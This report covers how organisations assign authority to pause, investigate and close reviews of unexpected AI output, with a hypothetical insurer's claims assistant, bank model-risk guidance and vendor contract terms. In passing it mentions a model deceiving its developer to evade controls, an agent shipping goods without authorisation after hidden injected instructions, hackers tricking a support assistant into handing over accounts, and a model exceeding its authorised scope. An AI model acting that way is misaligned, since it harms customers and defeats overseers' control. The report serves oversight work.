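# Reviewing unexpected AI output in an organisation: who has authority, and how disputes between operators, researchers and vendors are settled

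## What counts as unexpected output, and why the parties disagree about it

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write text, sort applications and answer customers, and increasingly let them take actions in other software. Many of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Sometimes these systems do things that nobody requested or predicted. In November 2024 a graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot about the challenges facing ageing adults, and it replied with a message that called the student a burden on society and ended by asking the student to die. In August 2023 Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible two-toned image that some users mistook for a photograph of their wall or ceiling. Both events are in the collection that Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues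 (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, assembled from public records.

When an AI system produces unexpected output, the organisation has to determine what happened, how serious it is and whether the system may keep running while it investigates. The system's operators, the researchers who study it and the vendor that supplied it often give different answers, in large part because they have different information and different things to lose.

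### Unexpected output, incident and near miss

In this report, unexpected output is text, a decision or an action by an AI system that those responsible for it did not foresee or cannot explain, whether or not it did harm. A system can therefore be wrong without its output being unexpected. If a summarising tool misstates a date in one document out of two hundred, and the team measured that rate before launch and set up a check for it, the error is a known one and someone corrects the date. If the same tool starts adding legal advice to its summaries, the output is unexpected because it is not among the team's known errors and the team has no check for it. A known error at ten times its usual rate is also unexpected if the team cannot explain the rise.

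People can argue about what "foresee" requires. Before the Gemini message, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors that its AI work might bring "risks related to harmful content". In a loose sense it foresaw the message, though hardly anyone would say it foresaw that a homework question would lead to such a message. A workable rule is to ask for a document that predates the event and describes this behaviour in this use, which a general warning doesn't do.

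Testing before launch will not eliminate unexpected output. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, such tests probe the failures that testers anticipated, and daily use brings attacks, purposes and behaviours they did not foresee.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost did. Other definitions differ. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts both alleged harm and near harm as incidents. The EU's AI Act defines only "serious incident", which covers harms that have occurred: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental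 rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable models, includes one case that requires no actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

So one person can truthfully say there was no incident while a colleague using a different definition insists there was. A review that starts from unexpected output avoids this dispute at the outset, because it can begin before anyone knows whether the event hurt somebody.

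### An invented case: the claims assistant

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses a vendor's AI assistant to summarise 40,000 claims a week. A clerk finds that some summaries include an unrequested recommendation to refuse the claim. Colleagues then check 4,000 summaries and find the same addition in 10 of them.

Ten summaries in 4,000 is 0.25%. If the insurer drew the 4,000 at random, that rate suggests about 100 such summaries a week, though the count is so small that anything from about 50 to 180 is plausible.

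The operations manager wants to carry on. The in-house researcher wants a pause. The vendor has rerun one prompt 20 times and seen nothing.

All three parties have their facts right. The manager can point to 399 clean summaries in every 400, the researcher to a behaviour that nobody predicted or can explain, and the vendor to its 20 clean reruns, although these are weak evidence about something this rare. The output is unexpected by any definition. Whether it is also an incident depends on whether a recommendation led the insurer to refuse a claim it should have paid, which nobody has yet checked. If a clerk caught such a refusal before the letter went out, it was a near miss.

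### What each party sees and stands to lose

In this report, operators are the people who run the system in daily work, including operations managers. The EU AI Act instead uses "operators" as a collective term for the six kinds of actor that *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps, including suppliers. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer".

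Operators see the effects of unexpected output, such as an odd letter, a complaint or a puzzled email from a clerk. Automated monitoring does not replace these observations. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Operators' main gap is knowledge of the model's weaknesses. They also bear the direct effects of a pause. In the invented case, 40,000 claims a week would need human summaries or would wait. An adverse finding reflects on whoever chose the system, and the organisation still has to answer to its customers. In 2024, Air Canada had to honour a discount after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

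A researcher is someone, inside or outside the organisation, whose job is to study how the system behaves. Researchers can run an input hundreds of times, vary it and count the results, so they see patterns that no single user would notice. They usually do not see what happened to the customer afterwards, or what the vendor changed last month. Pausing the system does them little harm, and a manager may fairly point that out. Missing a fault harms them more, though a false alarm will make their next warning easier to ignore. An in-house researcher also works for the employer that the finding may embarrass.

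The vendor is an outside company that supplies the model, the system built on it or a service such as testing. The EU legal term for the supplier of a system is "provider", which, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also covers public authorities and other bodies that develop AI. Vendors know about training, versions and past failures, and have sometimes seen the same behaviour at another customer, but they know much less about how this customer uses the output. A pause may cost a vendor revenue, and a finding against the model could cost far more because it is relevant to every other customer with the same model. Vendors therefore have a reason to look for the fault in the customer's set-up first.

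*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) centres its account of the supply chain on this division of knowledge. Developers know their models' limits but not how the models are used. Users know how they use the models but may not know the limits. The firms in between, often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, customise the models. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks isn't passed down the chain, but they add that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. Their work is legal analysis rather than measurement, and Microsoft, a large supplier of AI, funded it. Still, their account can explain the disagreement without assuming bad faith, because honest parties with these three views would disagree anyway.

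### Why an ordinary software fault is easier to settle

People investigating a fault in conventional software can reproduce it by repeating the input, then find the defect, fix it and confirm that the fault is gone. Microsoft, in a post on incident response for AI, describes how this routine fails for AI systems. A language model computes probabilities for what may come next and, in most commercial settings, chooses among the likely candidates partly at random, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer today may produce a harmless one tomorrow. A vendor can then report in good faith that it could not reproduce the fault, while the customer can be just as sure that the fault is real.

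The system may also have changed between the event and the test. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can change an AI system's behaviour without notifying the organisations that deploy it. If nobody recorded the version in use at the time of the event, a later test that finds no problem may have been run on a different system.

The parties also have to work out where the problem arose, and each possible cause has a different owner. In the invented case, an update could have changed the model. The insurer's own instructions to the assistant could contain a line that invites advice, such as a request to flag anything unusual. The assistant might retrieve old claim files in which human handlers had written "refuse". A connected tool, such as a fraud score, might supply a warning that the model turns into a recommendation. Or the damage might come mainly from how the output is used,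 if busy staff treat a stray sentence as a decision.

When an AI system produces unexpected output, the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the team that built the application blames the limits of the model, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry project whose contributors include Cisco, Meta and Anthropic. CoSAI proposes a framework of five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, model provider) with exactly one responsible party for each component. The parties then have to settle which layer's controls failed and who owns the fix.

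That helps when one layer failed, but it helps less when the problem comes from how several parts combine, a possibility that both Microsoft and Reed and colleagues describe. Suppose an update made the model more likely to follow an instruction that had caused no trouble for a year. The vendor can show that the new model follows instructions better, and the insurer can show that its instruction has not changed. Microsoft says an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and advises that the process allow for this instead of waiting for certainty.

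Investigators may not be able to establish why a system produced an output by asking it or reading its logs. The system will give a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues warn that this need not have any connection with the truth. Logs help only if they exist, and Microsoft observes that minimal logging and short retention protect users' privacy but also leave investigators with less of the record they need.

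### How far public records identify the parties

Outsiders find it even harder than the parties inside an organisation to tell whose system did what. The study by Allmendinger and colleagues gives some idea of how much harder, although its main purpose was to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

They gathered 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and the news articles cited in it, then identified the deployer, the provider and the supplier of the component that failed. It labelled each party as named, described but not named (such as "a US regional bank") or unknown, and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. A human coder checked 100 incidents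 and agreed closely with the main model across the labels.

The two models agreed more about who supplied a system (the provider) than about who was running it (the deployer). Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers over three runs. Even curators of incident records differ on who counts as a deployer. After hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

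The records name no organisation as provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse (about 45%). Records of other incidents may name only one of the two. When an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital, the records named Amazon but not the machine's maker.

The paper's headline figure of 1,901 incidents cannot show how often identification fails. An incident was included only if the coders had linked it to a company that files with the US securities regulator, and if that company had filed reports both before and after the event. Every incident in the group therefore has at least one identified party. The paper also does not give an overall share of incidents in which each party is named. The 6,771 incidents excluded for lack of a registered company cannot be used to work out that share, because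 many of them involve companies that are well known but private, such as OpenAI.

Component makers are even less visible. The main analysis leaves them out, and including them adds only 53 incidents, partly because the count again covers only companies with US filings, which excludes some of the best-known model suppliers. The insurer in the invented case knows its vendor's name but may not know whose model the vendor's product runs on.

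Only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) appear in investor filings by the company involved. This is weak evidence of concealment, since a single incident may be too small to matter to investors. But it does mean that people who rely on these filings to learn of faults will usually miss them.

### Three authorities that people run together

Authority in a review of unexpected output covers three different rights. The authority to pause is the right to stop or restrict the system before anyone knows the cause. The authority to investigate is the right to demand records, run tests, question staff and state a finding. The authority to close is the right to accept a finding, approve the remedy and let the system run again.

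Pausing a system, making a finding and closing a case call for different amounts of evidence. Suspicion is enough for a pause, which the organisation can reverse the same afternoon. A finding needs records and tests. Closing a case needs the finding plus a judgement, partly a business one, about the remaining risk. If the insurer treats all of this as one decision, the manager will reasonably demand proof before stopping anything, and about 100 more summaries containing a refusal will go out each week until that proof is ready. Microsoft's rule is to contain the harm first and investigate in parallel.

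Combining them also distorts the inquiry. If a pause counts as a verdict, the vendor has to oppose the pause. A manager who directs the investigation while paying for every idle day will be tempted to accept the quickest plausible explanation. A researcher who demanded the pause also has some interest in finding a fault that justifies it. The inquiry can even close by default, when the vendor restores an earlier version, the recommendations stop, and everyone goes back to work without checking whether the insurer wrongly refused any claims in the meantime.

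Technical control is also split. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the organisation using the system may need to disable an application or cut off a compromised connection during a security incident, while the provider may need to retrain the model, restrict what it can do or roll it back to an earlier version. The insurer can stop its assistant immediately but relies on the vendor to repair the model, which the vendor can do without ever learning what happened to the claimants. CoSAI describes a scenario in which the response stalls because no one has clear authority over detection, containment and remediation across the companies involved.

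An organisation may have reason to give one person all the authority. Microsoft wants somebody in command during an incident, with ownership that everyone understands, and a small firm may have only one qualified person anyway. This argument is strong for pausing the assistant, where an hour matters, but much weaker for closing a case, which can usually wait a few days for someone who neither ordered the pause nor paid for it. A person who must hold more than one authority can still make the decisions at separate times and record separate reasons, so that stopping the assistant on Monday does not commit anyone to a view about who was at fault.

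## Deciding in advance who may pause, investigate and close

If an organisation waits for an unexpected output before it chooses an investigator, everyone can see whom the choice favours. Once the clerk at the invented insurer has found the refusals, giving the inquiry to the operations manager looks like a decision to carry on, and giving it to the in-house researcher looks like a decision to stop. The insurer avoids that argument if it names people and their deputies by job title beforehand, when nobody yet knows whose work will be in question.

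The hardest role to fill is the review lead, the named person with authority to investigate a given case. An organisation can choose the lead from operations, the team that built or studies the system, the vendor, or a separate risk or safety function. It can also give the job to a committee.

### Choosing the review lead

Operations has the best case for leading a review when the main unknown is what happened to customers. The claims manager at the insurer can pull the files behind the ten summaries, ring the clerks who handled them and find out by lunchtime whether anyone received a refusal letter. No researcher or vendor could do that as fast. But during a pause, clerks have to summarise claims by hand. If each claim takes ten minutes, 40,000 claims take about 6,700 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly 180 people. A manager who has to find those people is likely to end the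 review as soon as the refusals stop appearing. Operations can reasonably lead when the output is easy to reverse and stays inside the organisation, as a draft might, provided someone from another department reads the finding.

The engineers who built or configured the system, and the researchers who study it, are better placed to lead when the main unknown is technical. They know where to find the assistant's instructions and when somebody last edited them, and they can run the tests. But an engineer who wrote the line inviting the assistant to flag anything unusual has a reason to look elsewhere first, and researchers may spend weeks on an interesting mechanism while nobody checks the claimants' letters. Either group can lead if the fault is plainly technical and someone outside the group decides when the case closes. A small AI company may have no alternative to letting the builders lead,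 because everyone who understands the model helped to build it.

The vendor's claim to lead an inquiry rests on its knowledge of the model, and it has to run its own inquiry when a fault affects many customers. But if it led the insurer's inquiry, it would be judging its own product. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes an imagined case of this kind, in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) ships goods from a warehouse at night without authorisation. One company blames unexpected commands, another reports that everything on its side ran normally, and nobody finds the cause. Both companies may be telling the truth, since the commands came from instructions hidden in an outside report. A vendor can sensibly lead a technical inquiry into its model, as long as the contract requires it to give the results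 to a review lead at the customer.

A separate risk or safety function is the natural place for the review lead because it didn't build the assistant and doesn't need it to meet a weekly target. Its failures are less obvious. Its staff may not know enough to question an engineer's explanation, and so end up only checking that the forms are complete. They may be too junior to get records from a busy department. And because a pause barely affects their own work, they can be slow to agree that a remaining risk is acceptable. The arrangement suits an organisation large enough to give the function at least one technically able person, a right to see the records and direct access to a senior executive.

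A committee is a poor investigator. Its members have other jobs and meet when their schedules allow, and they tend to settle on wording everyone can sign, even when the evidence favours one of them. If the logs expire before anyone copies them, no single member is accountable. A committee is more useful for closing a serious case whose remaining risk falls on several departments, because it brings claims, legal, security and research together, and people who took part in a decision will find it harder to undermine later.

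For the insurer, the review lead should come from the risk function. The in-house researcher should run the tests, the claims department should supply the customer files, and the vendor should answer questions about the model. This conclusion is based on incentives and access to information, not on measured results. If nobody in the risk function could read a log, the researcher would be the better lead, with someone from risk checking the finding.

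### The three lines model

Many large organisations, including banks and insurers, already separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. The best-known scheme is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in its present form in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second is the specialists in risk, compliance or security who help, monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which examines how well the arrangement works and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

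Applied to the claims assistant, the model works roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the claims department writes down what the assistant may do and which errors it expects.
2. The risk function questions that description and sets the error rate at which the claims department must report.
3. After launch, claims staff check the summaries, and stop the assistant if they find something that the description doesn't cover.
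4. The risk function receives the report, leads the review and challenges the claims department's account of events.
5. Some months later, internal audit takes a sample of closed cases. It checks whether people used the authority to pause when they should have, whether the review lead got the records and whether anyone carried out the remedies. It reports the results to the board.

An in-house researcher belongs to the first line if they report to the head of claims technology, however independent-minded they are, and to the second if they report to the chief risk officer. The vendor is outside the scheme, so the insurer needs an employee who is accountable for the vendor's part.

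The model sorts people by their relation to a risk, and an organisation can adopt it in full without deciding who may switch off an assistant. The risk function is part of management. It and the claims department answer to the same chief executive, who can pressure both if the pause becomes expensive. Internal audit is more independent, but it would lose that independence if it led the investigation, because it would later have to audit its own work.

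### Effective challenge in banking

US bank regulators have a more exacting description of the person who does the checking. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. In the guidance, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

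On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so a company policy that still cites SR 11-7 as current is out of date. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, rescinded the OCC's own copy of the 2011 guidance and the booklet that its examiners had used alongside it.

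Effective challenge survived the change. Under the new guidance a bank's work on a model typically runs like this:

1. The developers state the model's purpose, document its design and data, and test it. Business managers may question the methods, particularly when the results are unexpected.
2. People with the right expertise validate the model, generally before the bank first uses it. They examine the design and the evidence behind it, and compare the model's outputs with what happened in the world.
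3. The validators identify errors and limitations and clarify which uses are appropriate.
4. If performance departs meaningfully from expectations, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.
5. The bank keeps monitoring the model in use, because its products, customers and data change.
6. Where internal audit takes part, it judges whether these practices are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validation.

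The Federal Reserve also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if an urgent business need requires it. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The insurer could take a similar approach to closing a review, letting its assistant run again on simple claims while the work on complex ones continues.

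Under the 2026 guidance, a challenger needs expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". At the insurer, a compliance officer who cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in the files it retrieves lacks the expertise. The engineer who wrote the assistant's instructions has the expertise but not the independence. The in-house researcher may have both but lack standing, in which case the head of claims restarts the assistant despite the researcher's report. An organisation can easily miss this weakness when it fills the post, because a job description doesn't show whose objections managers act on.

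The two versions differ in how much weight they give to the independence of validators. In 2011 the regulators listed incentives, competence and influence as the basis of effective challenge. Validators were generally to be people who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the verdict. Developers and users could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. In 2026 the regulators still warned of conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but said that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the organisation is structured.

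That is a fair point, since a separate department can do careless work, but the older question about incentives is more useful for choosing a review lead. To answer it, the organisation has to consider what a person gains or loses from each possible finding. A separate department can have a stake in the finding too, for instance if its head earns a bonus when the assistant launches on time.

Neither version binds the insurer. The regulators wrote for banks, and they expect the 2026 guidance to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces new content such as text, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A claims assistant built on a language model would therefore fall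 outside the guidance even at a large bank, although the regulators add that the bank's own risk management should guide its controls on anything excluded. Effective challenge is still a good principle to apply to such a system, but an organisation that applies it shouldn't describe this as compliance.

The OCC has since introduced a framework that covers the excluded systems. Its bulletin of 4 November 2026, *Super Intelligence* (2026), says examiners will use the framework to review how banks use "super intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) groups sixteen topics under six headings. Under "oversight" examiners consider who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use, and under "assurance" they consider internal audit and independent challenge. The idea of a challenger therefore now extends to generative systems, though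 only as something examiners may look at. The OCC created no new requirements and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By that measure, the claims assistant became riskier when its summaries began to recommend refusals, even if nobody had changed the model. The insurer may have assigned authority for a summarising tool that later became closer to a tool for deciding claims. It should therefore review who holds each authority whenever the use of the system changes,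 not only when the software does.

Examiners are also interested in whether the person with authority can use it. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, oversight of high-consequence uses depends on staff having enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, another legal commentary, explains that this would require procedures to suspend a system or reverse its harmful actions, and records good enough to reconstruct what it did. Before the framework appeared, US regulators were already asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems, according to an October report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), based on people who spoke to Reuters.

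### What incident frameworks assign to whom

Frameworks written specifically for AI incidents might seem the obvious place to find a ready-made division of authority. They supply parts of one.

The most concrete guidance is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which contains an example matrix for organisations to adapt. The matrix separates the person who does a task from the person who is accountable for it. An incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident, taking the model offline and producing the report afterwards, while an AI engineer does the work. The engineer both carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it, and the commander is only consulted. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for statements to outsiders, which communications staff issue.

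So the commander holds the authority to pause, and the engineer holds most of the authority to investigate. The matrix has no row for putting the model back into service and no column for the vendor. Elsewhere, the Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to get approval from "leadership" at key stages of recovery, but it doesn't specify which leader. In its general division of duties, vendors look after model robustness, infrastructure security and standard guardrails, while customers look after prompts, filtering, compliance monitoring and incident detection.

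This design suits attacks, the framework's main subject. When an intruder has poisoned the training data, the engineer and the commander both want to find out how. Unexpected output is harder to handle because the engineer's own work may be the cause. An organisation that adopts the matrix for such cases should leave the technical work with the engineer but make someone else accountable for the investigation.

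The Japan AI Safety Institute addresses its approach book to chief AI officers, heads of information security, incident response teams and policymakers, but does not divide authority among them. It presents the book as a prompt for organisations rather than a list of best practices. The book's two measures of readiness are more useful here. Observability is how well people can understand a system's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it. Controllability is their ability to halt or modify what the system does. People who can only observe a system may be unable to contain a fault they can see, while those who can only control it cannot find the cause and tend to shut down too much.

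The two measures correspond closely to the authority to investigate and the authority to pause. If the insurer can only switch its assistant on or off, whoever holds the authority to pause must choose between 40,000 manual summaries a week and no restriction, and will hesitate. If the insurer could also strip out recommendations automatically, or send one type of claim to clerks, the same person could act much sooner. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends this sort of partial stop for AI agents, with a mechanism that isolates only the component causing the trouble. It illustrates the benefits with imagined before-and-after scenarios, which explain the idea but are not evidence that it works.

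The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST asks organisations to document roles and lines of communication, and makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. It also asks them to assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. It recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. NIST leaves each organisation to choose the people for these roles.

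### How AI laboratories divide the decision

An AI laboratory has to make the same choices, but its position is more complicated because it is the vendor of its models, employs the researchers who study them and often operates them too. The laboratories' published safety policies deal mainly with severe risks from their most capable models, and cover decisions about whether to train or release a model most fully. They therefore help show who has authority over large decisions, but contain less detail about who would investigate an odd output during routine work.

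The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives expert review to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. In the bank regulators' terms, the advisory group has the expertise, but its standing depends on an executive's willingness to listen.

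Anthropic gave its safety officer more formal power in the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied during 2025. The chief executive and this officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Because both had to agree, the officer had something close to a veto, although the officer still worked for the company and alongside the chief executive. The two shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, before going ahead.

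Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold requires a response plan. A corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, reviews and approves the plan. The framework does not specify which council decides in a given case or when a matter reaches the board of Alphabet, the parent company. Councils offer breadth, as committees usually do, but an outsider cannot easily tell who would answer for a bad decision.

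Some of these roles may have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised for it. This failure, which is unexpected output or something very close to it, was enough to stop a commercial launch.

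OpenAI has apparently not published a record of who took this decision. Outsiders don't know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended shelving the model, whether the chief executive agreed at once or needed persuading, or whether the board's committee took part. They also don't know what result would allow a later release, or who would judge that result. These details matter to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. If the chief executive agreed with the researchers, the case shows that OpenAI's leaders took good advice on this occasion. It would be much stronger evidence of the researchers' authority if they had prevailed over an executive who wanted to launch.

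### Assigning the three authorities

At the insurer, the authority to pause the assistant should be easy to reach and hard to abuse. Two people can hold it independently, one in claims and one in research, so either can act without persuading the other. They may not restart the assistant, because restarting is part of the authority to close. If the person whose work the pause disrupts could also lift it, they might do so out of impatience.

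The review lead comes from the risk function. The chief risk officer closes the case after hearing from the head of claims, who knows what problems the pause is causing, and reading any written dissent, which is kept with the finding. This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the chief risk officer manages the review lead, so the finding is not independent of the person who closes the case. Internal audit should therefore include such cases in its sample. Second, the chief risk officer is little affected by delay. Setting a date for the decision and requiring written reasons for missing it would help.

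| Authority | Holder at the insurer | Deputy | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Duty manager in claims or in-house researcher, each acting alone | IT manager on call | May stop or restrict the assistant but not restart it |
| Investigate | Operational risk manager, as review lead | A second risk manager | May demand records from claims, IT and research, and from the vendor as far as the contract allows; alone decides the wording of the finding |
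| Close | Chief risk officer, after hearing the head of claims | General counsel | Must not have ordered the pause; gives written reasons and may set conditions for the restart |

An organisation of 30 people with no research staff cannot copy this, and much of it would be wasted there. It probably has no risk function or internal audit, and the managing director may well have chosen the AI system personally. But a pause often causes little disruption, because a small team can go back to its old way of working for a few days. The organisation can therefore pause on weak evidence, and should let anyone do so.

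Investigation is harder because the review lead will rarely be able to establish why a model produced an output, and shouldn't pretend to. But any careful manager can find out who received the output, what they did with it and whether anybody changed the settings that week. To look into the cause, the organisation can hire a consultant for a few days, preferably one who did not sell or install the system. If the cause remains unknown, the organisation can still close the case by restricting the system to work that a person checks.

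| Authority | Holder in an organisation of 30 | Deputy | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any member of staff for their own work; the office manager for everyone | Any other manager | Staff tell the office manager the same day; nobody needs proof |
| Investigate | A manager from a team that does not use the system, with a consultant for technical questions | A manager from another team | Did not choose or configure the system; may ask the vendor for records |
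| Close | Managing director | A board member or outside adviser | The deputy decides if the managing director chose the system or ordered the pause |

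## What to agree with vendors before a problem arises

The insurer's review lead can order the claims, IT and research departments to hand over records because the chief risk officer backs the order. The vendor's staff don't report to the chief risk officer, so the review lead's authority over them comes from the contract. If the contract has no terms on access, the review lead may have no authority over them.

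The insurer has the ten summaries that recommend refusal, the claim files and its own instructions to the assistant. The vendor knows, or can find out, which version of the model ran that day, which files the assistant retrieved and what changed that month. It also has the complete text the model received, which may include vendor instructions that customers never see. Without these records, the review lead can describe the fault but can't check the vendor's statement that nothing changed. The vendor may well help anyway, but it would be deciding how much to reveal when a finding could harm it most. The insurer is better placed to negotiate access to these records before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

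### Who answers for which part

A customer first needs to know which company holds what. The full text of the Coalition for Secure AI's five-layer scheme, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), divides an AI system roughly like this:

| Layer | What it covers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules for use, legal compliance, staff training | The organisation using the system |
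| Information | Which data the system may see, who has access, filtering of content | Mostly the organisation using the system; the model provider for filtering |
| Application | The product's design, safety checks and connections to data | The application developer |
| Platform | Computing power and the service that runs the model | The cloud or platform provider for computing; the model provider for the model's safety and auditability |
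| Model provider | Training data, testing, versions and known weaknesses | The model provider |

The insurer bought a finished product, so its vendor is the application developer, and the model provider may be another company. CoSAI makes the customer responsible for configuring a finished product and for its business rules. The insurer is therefore responsible if the problem comes from the instruction to flag anything unusual, but the vendor is probably responsible if it comes from how the assistant selects old claim files.

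CoSAI's matrix divides responsibility less clearly than its rule of one responsible party per component suggests. For finished applications, it marks the customer's part as "Shared" in four of the five layers. This means that both sides have defined, complementary duties, but the two companies still have to define them. The matrix also makes the model provider accountable for a model's auditability and gives the organisation using the model a supporting role, so the insurer depends on others for the technical record. The framework is a good agenda for negotiating a contract, but it can't replace one. Parts of it also need checking, since its banking example relies on SR 11-7, which US regulators had replaced the month before.

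### Two templates from public buyers

Public buyers in the EU and the US have published contract wording that a private company can borrow. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies buying systems that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, meaning they could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document that does not reflect its official position. According to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, they are non-binding and replaced a 2023 draft on 5 March 2025.

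The Commission also offers a light version for other systems. Sanchez-Graells objected in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2023 light version had no default terms on corrective action or audit, so a buyer who started from it could easily omit protection it needed. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, however, even the light version may be overkill in many cases. A tool that drafts the staff newsletter, for example, has little need for an audit clause. For a claims assistant, the insurer would do better to start from the high-risk version and delete what it doesn't need.

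On 28 September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, issued a clause on large language models that took effect on 19 October. It applies where the model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) traces the clause to M-25-22, a White House budget office memo instructing agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause is a "deviation", which GSA can use immediately while formal rulemaking follows, so the wording may change again. GSA circulated different drafts in March and June, so it helps buyers to check which version a commentary describes.

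The Commission wrote its clauses mainly so that a buyer can check compliance, and GSA wrote its clause mainly to protect government data. Neither was written to help a customer find out why a system produced a particular output, so both need additional terms for that.

### Keeping and exporting logs

Under the EU clauses, the supplier must build the system to record events automatically, keep the logs it controls until the contract ends, and then hand them over. Real-time access is optional. A review lead needs the logs in the first week of a review, so the insurer should take that option or set a deadline for exporting them.

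GSA's clause covers systems that work through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents. The contractor must give the agency access to a summary of the steps the system records and an audit trail that the agency's own software can read, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A similar term could show the insurer whether the assistant had retrieved old files containing the word "refuse". It would not explain the model's internal reasoning, which GSA expressly leaves out. According to Mondaq, GSA also excluded metadata and logs from its definition of the outputs that the government owns. A buyer that copies the ownership terms therefore needs a separate right to the logs.

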